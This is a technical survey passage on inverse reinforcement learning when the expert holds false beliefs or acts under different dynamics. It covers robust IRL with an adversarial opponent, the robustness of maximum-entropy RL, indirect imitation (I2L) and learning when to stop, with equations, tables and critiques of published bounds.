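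*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with several models of human bias from psychology. A wrong model could produce large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. These results are more encouraging than the worst-case theorems, at least for the kinds of bias tested.

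Newer work mostly states explicitly how its results depend on the assumed model of the expert. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) points out that different assumptions about the expert, including that its loss is below a fixed threshold, lead to different target rewards for the same policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes a wrong model of the expert from a function class that is too limited. In the first case, the fitted reward is still well defined, but it may not be the expert's true reward.

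*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a positive result for experts who are slightly mistaken about the task, meaning that they are soft-optimal for a reward close to the true one. Under new dynamics, a policy trained on the learned reward performs as well as the expert would, apart from estimation error. More data removes the estimation error but not the shortfall caused by the expert's mistaken reward. The learner must still know the dynamics the expert plans with.

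### Experts with false beliefs

People often don't know how their environment works. If an expert plans with a believed accident rate $b$, its log-odds of $a_1$ are $(1-b)D$, and the real accident rate has no effect on its choice. Log-odds of 1.6 could come from $b=0$ and $D=1.6$, from $b=0.2$ and $D=2$, or from $b=0.6$ and $D=4$. An expert who wants to reach $s_2$, with $D=-1.6$, and believes the controls are swapped would also have log-odds of 1.6. With more demonstrations of the same task, the learner can estimate the log-odds more precisely, but it still can't tell which combination of beliefs and desires produced them.

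Many combinations of a reward and a way of planning explain the same behaviour, and a preference for simple explanations is not enough to pick out the true one (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018). *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites this result and recommends collecting behaviour on tasks whose rewards are known. Researchers can use this data to fit a model of the person or, as the paper proposes, to learn the mapping from behaviour to rewards directly.

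#### Learning beliefs from known tasks

Reddy and colleagues use known tasks to estimate beliefs. If $D$ is known to be 2, log-odds of 1.6 imply $b=0.2$. In general, they give a person several tasks with known rewards $R_i$ and look for one set of believed dynamics $\hat T$ that explains the actions in all of them:

$$\min_{Q_1,\dots,Q_n,\,\hat T}\;-\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q_i(s,a)=\mathbb E_{s'\sim\hat T}\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big].$$

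Here $D_i$ contains the demonstrations for task $i$, and $\pi_i$ and $V_i$ are the soft-optimal policy and soft value computed from $Q_i$. In practice the algorithm replaces the constraint with a penalty on the squared difference between its two sides.

Even with known rewards, one task is not enough to infer what the person believes their actions do, because a model in which those actions always lead straight to the goal may explain all of their behavior. Using several tasks with different goals rules this out. Reddy and colleagues also try assuming that the person believes each action has the real effect of some action, though perhaps a different one.

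In a test of the method on a 7-by-7 grid, simulated users were mistaken about which of the four movement buttons did what. The estimates of their beliefs became more accurate as the number of tasks grew, and the beliefs were easier to learn when the mix-up was the same in every cell. Restricting the beliefs helped in some cases, but the effect varied when the mix-up differed between cells.

The grid also provided a test of reward inference. Standard maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the users knew the real controls, failed to recover useful rewards. It recovered accurate rewards when it instead used the users' beliefs, as estimated from known tasks. Estimating rewards and beliefs together, without known tasks, did better than random but much worse than the two-stage method, as we would expect if rewards and beliefs are confounded.

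Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The nine possible landing sites served as the known tasks. In the beliefs that best fit their play, the game ran slower than it really did, which is consistent with players underestimating the forces on the craft. An assistant used these beliefs to work out which next state a player expected, then chose the action that would come closest to producing it. With this help, players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

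The study shows that the estimated beliefs are useful, but it gives only indirect evidence that people hold them. Slow reactions could also make someone play as if the game were slower. The assistant reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, and the study did not compare the assistant with simply slowing the craft down. The models of belief were also small, with at most seven parameters in the continuous tasks.

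#### Estimating rewards and dynamics together

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, start from demonstrations alone, with no known tasks. They distinguish the real dynamics $T$ from the believed dynamics $\hat T$ and maximise the likelihood of everything in the record:

$$\sum_t\Big[\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;R,\hat T)+\log T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

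The observed transitions provide information about $T$, while the actions depend on $R$ and $\hat T$. If nothing connects $\hat T$ to $T$, $R$ and $\hat T$ remain confounded. Herman and colleagues therefore assume in their experiments that the expert's beliefs are correct, so $\hat T=T$.

With this assumption, the expert's actions provide extra information about the dynamics. If an expert takes a long way around a forest, the forest is probably hard to cross, even if the record contains few attempts to cross it. In the test, a simulated expert navigated a map based on a satellite image. A step succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. Joint estimation recovered the transition probabilities and the expert's policy more accurately than methods that first estimated the dynamics from transitions alone, especially with few demonstrations. It also predicted behaviour better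 on a second map.

The expert in this test was soft-optimal and knew the true dynamics, so the test did not cover experts with false beliefs. If the learner wrongly assumes that the expert knows the true dynamics, it can infer the wrong reward. Suppose accidents really happen 20% of the time, but an expert with $D=2$ believes the rate is 60%. Its log-odds are 0.8. The learner estimates the real rate correctly from the transitions, assumes that the expert knows it, and infers $D=1$.

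Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the assumption that the expert's beliefs are correct with a prior on how accurate they are likely to be. They estimate the reward and the dynamics the expert believes in together from a fixed data set. The learned policy was most robust when the prior treated the expert as highly accurate, and in simulated robot tasks the method outperformed earlier methods that also learn from fixed data. A plausible reason is that trusting the expert favours models in which departing from its behaviour turns out badly, which makes the learner cautious where it has little data. That would help imitation even if the estimated beliefs and reward differed from the expert's.

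## Methods for an unknown difference in dynamics

The difference between the expert's dynamics and the learner's is often unknown, and the learner may not be able to choose where to observe the expert. Viano and colleagues propose assuming only that the difference stays within some limit. Their learner trains against the worst dynamics within that limit and still has to reproduce the expert's state visits.

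### Training against an opponent

For a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the method considers every environment with dynamics in the set

$$\mathcal T_\alpha=\big\{\alpha T^L+(1-\alpha)\bar T\;:\;\bar T\text{ any transition probabilities}\big\}.$$

At each step, the learner's own dynamics $T^L$ apply with probability $\alpha$, and arbitrary dynamics apply otherwise. Viano and colleagues describe the set of resulting dynamics as all those within L1 distance $2(1-\alpha)$ of $T^L$, which is correct if the learner's transitions are deterministic. If they are random, the set is smaller, because every outcome keeps at least $\alpha$ times its probability under $T^L$. For example, if the learner has accidents and the expert has none, the expert's dynamics are outside the set for every positive $\alpha$.

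The learner can only act in its own environment, so the method replaces $\bar T$ with an opponent. At each step, with probability $1-\alpha$, the opponent chooses the action instead of the learner. The opponent is weaker than the worst possible $\bar T$ because it can only cause outcomes that some action could cause from the current state.

For a given reward $\theta$, the player maximises reward plus the entropy of its own choices, and the opponent minimises the same total. Two-player soft value iteration repeats the updates

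$$Q(s,a,b)=\theta(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[\alpha T^L(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\alpha)T^L(s'\mid s,b)\big]V(s'),$$

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\min_b Q(s,a,b)\Big),$$

where $a$ is the player's action and $b$ the opponent's. Taking a minimum never magnifies differences, so each sweep still shrinks the error by a factor of at least $\gamma$.

The two actions appear in separate terms, so the opponent's best choice does not depend on the player's. It always takes the action with the lowest expected next value. The player's log-odds of choosing $a$ over $a'$ are

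$$\alpha\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[T^L(s'\mid s,a)-T^L(s'\mid s,a')\big]V(s').$$

At $\alpha=1$ this is the ordinary soft-optimal policy.

The full algorithm is:

1. Choose $\alpha$ and start from any reward $\theta$.
2. Solve the game for $\theta$ to get a player policy $\pi^{\text{pl}}$ and an opponent policy $\pi^{\text{op}}$.
3. Compute the state occupancy of the mixture $\alpha\pi^{\text{pl}}+(1-\alpha)\pi^{\text{op}}$ in the learner environment.
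4. Lower the reward of states that the mixture visits more often than the expert did, and raise the reward of states it visits less often.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the occupancies agree, then deploy the player without the opponent.

The mixture of player and opponent matches the expert, but only the player acts after training. During training, the opponent's actions stand in for accidents in the expert's environment, so the player doesn't have to reproduce those accidents on purpose.

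### Choosing the opponent's strength

In the three-state example with $\gamma=1/2$, where only the expert has accidents, at a rate of 0.2, the hard-optimal expert reaches the good state $s_1$ with probability 0.8. The opponent always takes $a_2$, which leads to the bad state. If the player takes $a_1$ with probability $p$, the mixture takes it with probability $\alpha p$, so matching the expert requires $p=0.8/\alpha$. The player then earns $2p-1$ when it acts without the opponent.

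The table also includes an expert that is soft-optimal at $\beta=1$. It reaches $s_1$ with probability 0.666, so $p=0.666/\alpha$. The gaps are relative to $\pi_1$, the policy learned from the same kind of expert without mismatch.

| $\alpha$ | Player's probability of $a_1$, hard-optimal expert | Gap, hard-optimal expert | Player's probability of $a_1$, soft-optimal expert | Gap, soft-optimal expert |
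|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain method) | 0.800 | 0.400 | 0.666 | 0.430 |
| 0.95 | 0.842 | 0.316 | 0.701 | 0.360 |
| 0.9 | 0.889 | 0.222 | 0.740 | 0.282 |
| 0.85 | 0.941 | 0.118 | 0.783 | 0.195 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.832 | 0.098 |

The disappearance of the gap at $\alpha=0.8$ is Theorem 4 of Viano and colleagues, who recommend $1-\alpha=d/2$.

With this $\alpha$, the opponent interferes exactly as often as the expert had accidents, so the player effectively trains in the expert's environment. With the soft-optimal expert, the fitted reward difference between $s_1$ and $s_2$ is 2, the true value. The player's policy is then the same as the expert's, and the remaining gap of 0.098 is the loss from copying it. The learner could also remove this loss by keeping the fitted reward and computing a new soft-optimal policy without the opponent.

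An even stronger opponent does no harm here. If the expert is hard-optimal and $\alpha$ is below 0.8, the mixture cannot reach $s_1$ as often as the expert does, so the fitted reward difference grows without limit and the player always takes $a_1$.

The method can fail when accidents are common, as a counterexample that is not from the paper shows. Suppose the expert's accident rate is 0.8, so the recommended $\alpha$ is 0.2. The hard-optimal expert still always takes $a_1$ but ends up in $s_2$ four times in five. If the algorithm starts from equal rewards and the opponent splits ties evenly, the mixture first takes $a_1$ half the time, which is too often. The algorithm lowers the reward of $s_1$, and the opponent then tries to force the player into $s_1$. The player ends up always taking $a_2$ and earns −1, whereas the plain method earns −0.6. The proof of Theorem 4 assumes that the opponent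 heads for the state the expert visited less often, so the result requires an accident rate below one half.

Choosing $\alpha$ well requires an estimate of the mismatch, which Viano and colleagues suggest getting from methods that infer the expert's dynamics. However, a learner with a good estimate of those dynamics could also use reward transfer. The robust method is more useful when the learner knows roughly how large the mismatch is but not how the dynamics differ.

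### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 3 bounds the performance gap of the robust method when the mixture matches the expert exactly:

$$\left|V_{M^L}^{\pi_1}-V_{M^L}^{\pi^{\text{pl}}}\right|\le\frac{|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\big\{\gamma d+2(1-\alpha)\big\}.$$

The first term is the whole bound for the plain method. The same argument applies to the mixture because its return equals the expert's. The second term is the most the return can change when the opponent is removed.

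The bound is therefore weaker than the one for the plain method whenever $\alpha<1$. In the example with $\alpha=0.8$, it is 2.4, compared with 0.8 for the plain method, although the actual gap falls from 0.4 to 0. The mixture earns 0.4 less than $\pi_1$, and removing the opponent gains 0.4. The proof adds the sizes of these two changes, although they have opposite signs. Removing the opponent improves the return under the fitted reward, but whether it improves the true return depends on how well the two rewards agree.

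Theorem 9 covers the case where no policy can match the expert. In the preprint, the bound is

$$\frac{|R|_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big\{\gamma d+2\gamma(1-\alpha)^2+D(\pi^*_E,\pi^{\text{pl}})+\gamma\big[\alpha d+(1-\alpha)\,d(T^E,\bar T^*)\big]\Big\},$$

where $\bar T^*$ is the worst choice of $\bar T$ and $D$ is the distance between policies from Lemma 1. The second term is again the cost of removing the opponent, and the remaining terms bound the effect of the failure to match. Viano and colleagues conclude that an opponent can improve the guarantee if the expert's dynamics are closer to $\bar T^*$ than to the learner's dynamics.

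The square in the second term appears to be a mistake. Removing the opponent changes the dynamics by $(1-\alpha)\,d(\bar T^*,T^L)$, which can be as large as $2(1-\alpha)$. With this correction, the terms that depend directly on $\alpha$ are, apart from the factor $\gamma$,

$$(1-\alpha)\,d(\bar T^*,T^L)+\alpha\,d(T^E,T^L)+(1-\alpha)\,d(T^E,\bar T^*).$$

By the triangle inequality, this sum is at least $d(T^E,T^L)$, its value at $\alpha=1$. An opponent can therefore improve the guarantee only by bringing the player's policy closer to the expert's. The conference version by Viano and colleagues has a different bound, but its proof applies Lemma 1 to policies that are soft-optimal for different rewards, although the lemma requires the same reward. The case for the method therefore rests on examples and experiments.

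### The experiments of 2021

Viano and colleagues tested the method on four gridworlds and on Objectworld, a grid where the reward depends on the distance to coloured objects. They varied the noise, the rate of random jumps, from 0 to 0.2 for the expert and from 0 to 0.1 for the learner, in steps of 0.05. They compared the method with the plain method and with the true optimum of the learner environment. In another gridworld, they used only three features to describe the cells.

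The results are mostly plots. The table gives the approximate range of returns on their axes and the best-performing value of $\alpha$ for each learner.

| Environment | Returns plotted | Best $\alpha$, learner noise 0 | Best $\alpha$, learner noise 0.05 | Best $\alpha$, learner noise 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld 1 | −300 to −150 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Gridworld 2 | −90 to −40 | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
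| Gridworld 3 | −60 to −35 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gridworld 4 | −80 to −30 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Objectworld | −7 to −4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Gridworld with three features | −22 to −14 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

As the expert's noise increased, the robust method stayed closer to the optimum than the plain one. In the first gridworld, with learner noise of 0.05, the robust method's return began to fall linearly once the expert's noise exceeded 0.10 for $\alpha=0.95$ and 0.15 for $\alpha=0.9$. As the theory suggests, the decline began when the difference between the expert's and learner's noise exceeded $1-\alpha$.

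When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the plain one. Viano and colleagues attribute this to robust training being too cautious. A possible reason the opponent doesn't help here is that the set $\mathcal T_\alpha$ contains environments noisier than the learner's, but doesn't contain a noiseless expert environment if the learner's has any noise.

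The main comparison somewhat favours the robust method, because it reports the $\alpha$ with the highest true return in each learner environment. A real learner could not choose $\alpha$ this way, since it doesn't know the true reward. But the test was not tailored to the method, because the noise could move the agent to any cell, while the opponent can only move it to a neighbouring one.

For continuous states and actions, Viano and colleagues added an opponent to relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates its updates from sampled trajectories. The agent had to cross a square while avoiding its centre, and noise sometimes replaced its action with a step towards the centre. The version with the opponent outperformed the version without it on average over five runs. The noise levels were the same as on the grids, but this noise was much more like the opponent's disturbance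 than the grid noise was.

### Are soft-optimal policies already robust?

A soft-optimal policy spreads probability across actions, which can protect it against changes in the dynamics. Suppose two equally good routes lead to a goal with reward 1, and one of them becomes blocked after training. A policy that always takes the same route gets 0 in the worst case, while one that picks each route with probability 1/2 gets 1/2 on average, whichever route is blocked.

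Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, make this idea precise. Their first theorem concerns changes to the reward. An adversary sees the policy and replaces the reward $r$ with another reward $\tilde r$, subject to a budget $b$:

$$\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_t\log\sum_a\exp\big(r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)\big)\right]\le b.$$

The worst return the adversary can cause is the entropy-regularised return at $\beta=1$, up to a constant that does not affect which policy is best. To see why, note that for any numbers $x(a)$,

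$$\log\sum_a e^{x(a)}\ge\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)x(a)+\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)).$$

With $x=r-\tilde r$, the adversary can lower the expected total reward by at most $b$ minus the policy's total entropy.

For example, suppose a policy makes a single choice between two actions, each with a reward of 1, and the adversary has a budget of $\log2$. If the policy always takes the first action, the adversary can lower that action's reward by almost 0.69, provided it raises the other's enough. The adversary cannot lower the expected reward of a policy that chooses between them with equal probability.

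The second theorem concerns changes to the dynamics, in tasks with $K$ steps and positive rewards. It applies to a policy trained on a different, pessimistic reward:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1K\log r(s,a)+\mathcal H\big(T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big).$$

The logarithm makes the policy averse to risk, and the second term favours actions with random outcomes. Let $J(\pi;T,r)$ be the entropy-regularised return. The theorem states that

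$$\min_{\tilde T}J(\pi;\tilde T,r)\ge K\exp\big(J(\pi;T,\bar r)\big),$$

where the minimum is over a set of dynamics that depends on the policy. A corollary gives the same lower bound for ordinary return when the adversary changes both the reward and the dynamics.

The set limits the average size of the ratios $T/\tilde T$ along the policy's path, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. This limit is at least the policy's total expected entropy, so the guarantee covers larger disturbances for more random policies. The theorem does not apply if a disturbance makes a previously possible transition impossible, for example by completely blocking a route, because the ratio is then infinite. However, Eysenbach and Levine found in a simulated pushing task that a soft policy often avoided a new obstacle that a deterministic policy almost always hit.

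They stress that a soft policy is not robust with respect to the reward it was trained on, and that robustness appears only at fairly high temperatures. In the three-state example, softness doesn't help against accidents because only one action can reach the good state. If the accident rate rises from 0 to 0.2 after training, the hard-optimal policy earns 0.6 and the soft-optimal one earns 0.409.

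An earlier paper, *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019), proves a kind of converse for rewards. For any set of possible rewards, there is a single reward whose soft-optimal policy performs best in the worst case. That reward is $\log\pi^*(a\mid s)$, where $\pi^*$ is the robust policy, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

None of these results protects an imitator from a difference between its dynamics and the expert's. Eysenbach and Levine consider an agent with a known reward whose environment changes after training. For an imitator, the difference in dynamics affects the demonstrations, and the imitator does worse because it has to match them, whatever the weight on entropy. The robustness results are more relevant to a learner that trains in an inaccurate simulator, but they would still require the right pessimistic reward, which matching the expert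 does not generally produce.

### Imitating states through an intermediary

Gangwani and Peng's method, indirect imitation learning (I2L), needs no estimate of the mismatch and no model of either environment. The learner receives only the expert's states and can practise in its own environment. It keeps a small buffer of its own trajectories that most resemble the expert's states. It then imitates these trajectories, which include actions that work in its environment. As the learner improves, better trajectories replace the worst ones in the buffer.

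A neural network judges resemblance by estimating the Wasserstein distance, a measure from optimal transport. The method relies on a simple inequality. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then

$$\mathbb E_{\rho^E}[f]\ge\mathbb E_{\tilde\rho}[f]-L\,W(\rho^E,\tilde\rho),$$

where $\tilde\rho$ is the buffer's distribution. Gangwani and Peng apply this to the likelihood of the expert's behaviour, so it gives the method an objective to maximise but no guarantee on return.

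The same inequality gives a conditional guarantee. If the true reward depends only on the state and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, a learner whose state occupancy is within $w$ of the expert's earns within $Lw/(1-\gamma)$ of the expert's return. But nothing ensures that $w$ is small, and even with $w=0$ the learner would reproduce the expert's accidents.

The experiments used one demonstration of 1,000 states for each of four simulated walking and running tasks. The table compares I2L with generative adversarial imitation from observation (GAIfO), which matches transitions between states.

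| Task | GAIfO, same dynamics | GAIfO, half gravity | I2L, same dynamics | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 3,122 | 2,995 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

I2L's return fell much less than GAIfO's on Half-Cheetah and Ant, though on Ant it still fell by half. Doubling the density of Half-Cheetah's body reduced I2L's return to 3,975, while the return of a state-matching version of generative adversarial imitation learning fell from 5,974 to 923. These figures don't show how much of each loss was avoidable, because the best possible return under the changed dynamics is unknown.

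Later work on state-only imitation includes the 2022 paper by Viano and colleagues on inaccurate simulators and *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity*, whose advisor has a role similar to the buffer's.

### Stopping when the demonstrations run out

A learner can also stop when it no longer knows what the expert would do. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) study a learner that has demonstrations with actions from a training environment, and records of the states that the same expert visited in a test environment with different dynamics. The learner cannot practise in either environment. It must output a policy and a stopping rule. It should rarely stop in the training environment, and its cost up to the stopping point in the test environment should be close to the expert's.

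For deterministic policies, the algorithm finds every policy in a given class that agrees with all the demonstrations. It chooses one of these to act and a few others to serve as validators. The learner stops at the first state where any validator would act differently from the chosen policy.

A few validators are enough. The minimax theorem lets us assume that the expert's policy is drawn from a known distribution over the remaining candidates. If we draw $k$ validators from the same distribution, then by symmetry the expert is the first of these $k+1$ policies to disagree with the learner with probability at most $1/(k+1)$. Otherwise, the learner stops before it departs from the expert. The algorithm uses the state records from the test environment to construct a suitable distribution over validators without knowing the expert's policy.

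With $n$ trajectories of each kind and a class of $N$ policies that includes the expert's, the stopping rate in training is of order $\sqrt{(\log N)/n}$, up to logarithmic factors, and so is the excess cost in the test environment as a fraction of the largest possible cost. The bound holds however different the two environments are, and it depends on the length of the task only through the largest possible cost and the size of the class.

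A soft-optimal expert needs a different rule because it randomises. The learner adds up the differences between its action probabilities and each validator's, and stops when any total exceeds a threshold. The guarantee is weaker, with the part of the error that comes from the demonstrations shrinking only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving that part takes sixteen times as many demonstrations.

In the experiments, the expert took over whenever the learner stopped. The table shows how much this arrangement improved the return in the test environment over a learner that never stops, as a share of the difference between that learner's return and the expert's.

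| Task | Change in the test environment | Share of the difference recovered | Episodes stopped in training environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 40% more mass | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | harder game mode | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | harder game mode | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | harder game mode | 61% | 3.5% |
| BipedalWalker | motor torque cut to 40% | 51% | 1.6% |

The expert earns part of the recovered return itself after taking over. The implementation also approximated the algorithm, and choosing validators carefully clearly beat choosing them at random only on Pendulum. Under milder changes to BipedalWalker, the method recovered just 11–14% of the difference. Stopping helps little if a change never takes the learner to unfamiliar states, or does so too late for the expert to recover.

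Goel and colleagues limit how often the learner stops in training, but a large change in dynamics can make it stop in nearly every test episode. Their main guarantee also assumes that the expert follows the same policy in both environments, whereas the expert of Viano and colleagues adapts its policy to each. Suppose the controls are reversed between the two environments and the expert adapts. Every policy that fits the demonstrations then takes the expert's training action in $s_0$, so no validator disagrees, and the learner goes to the bad state without stopping. An extension allows the expert's policy to differ between environments, but its guarantee weakens as the difference grows, and in this example the expert's two policies differ in every episode.

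The state records from the test environment are also a strong requirement. A learner that had them and knew its own dynamics could match the records directly, so the mismatch with the training environment would no longer matter.
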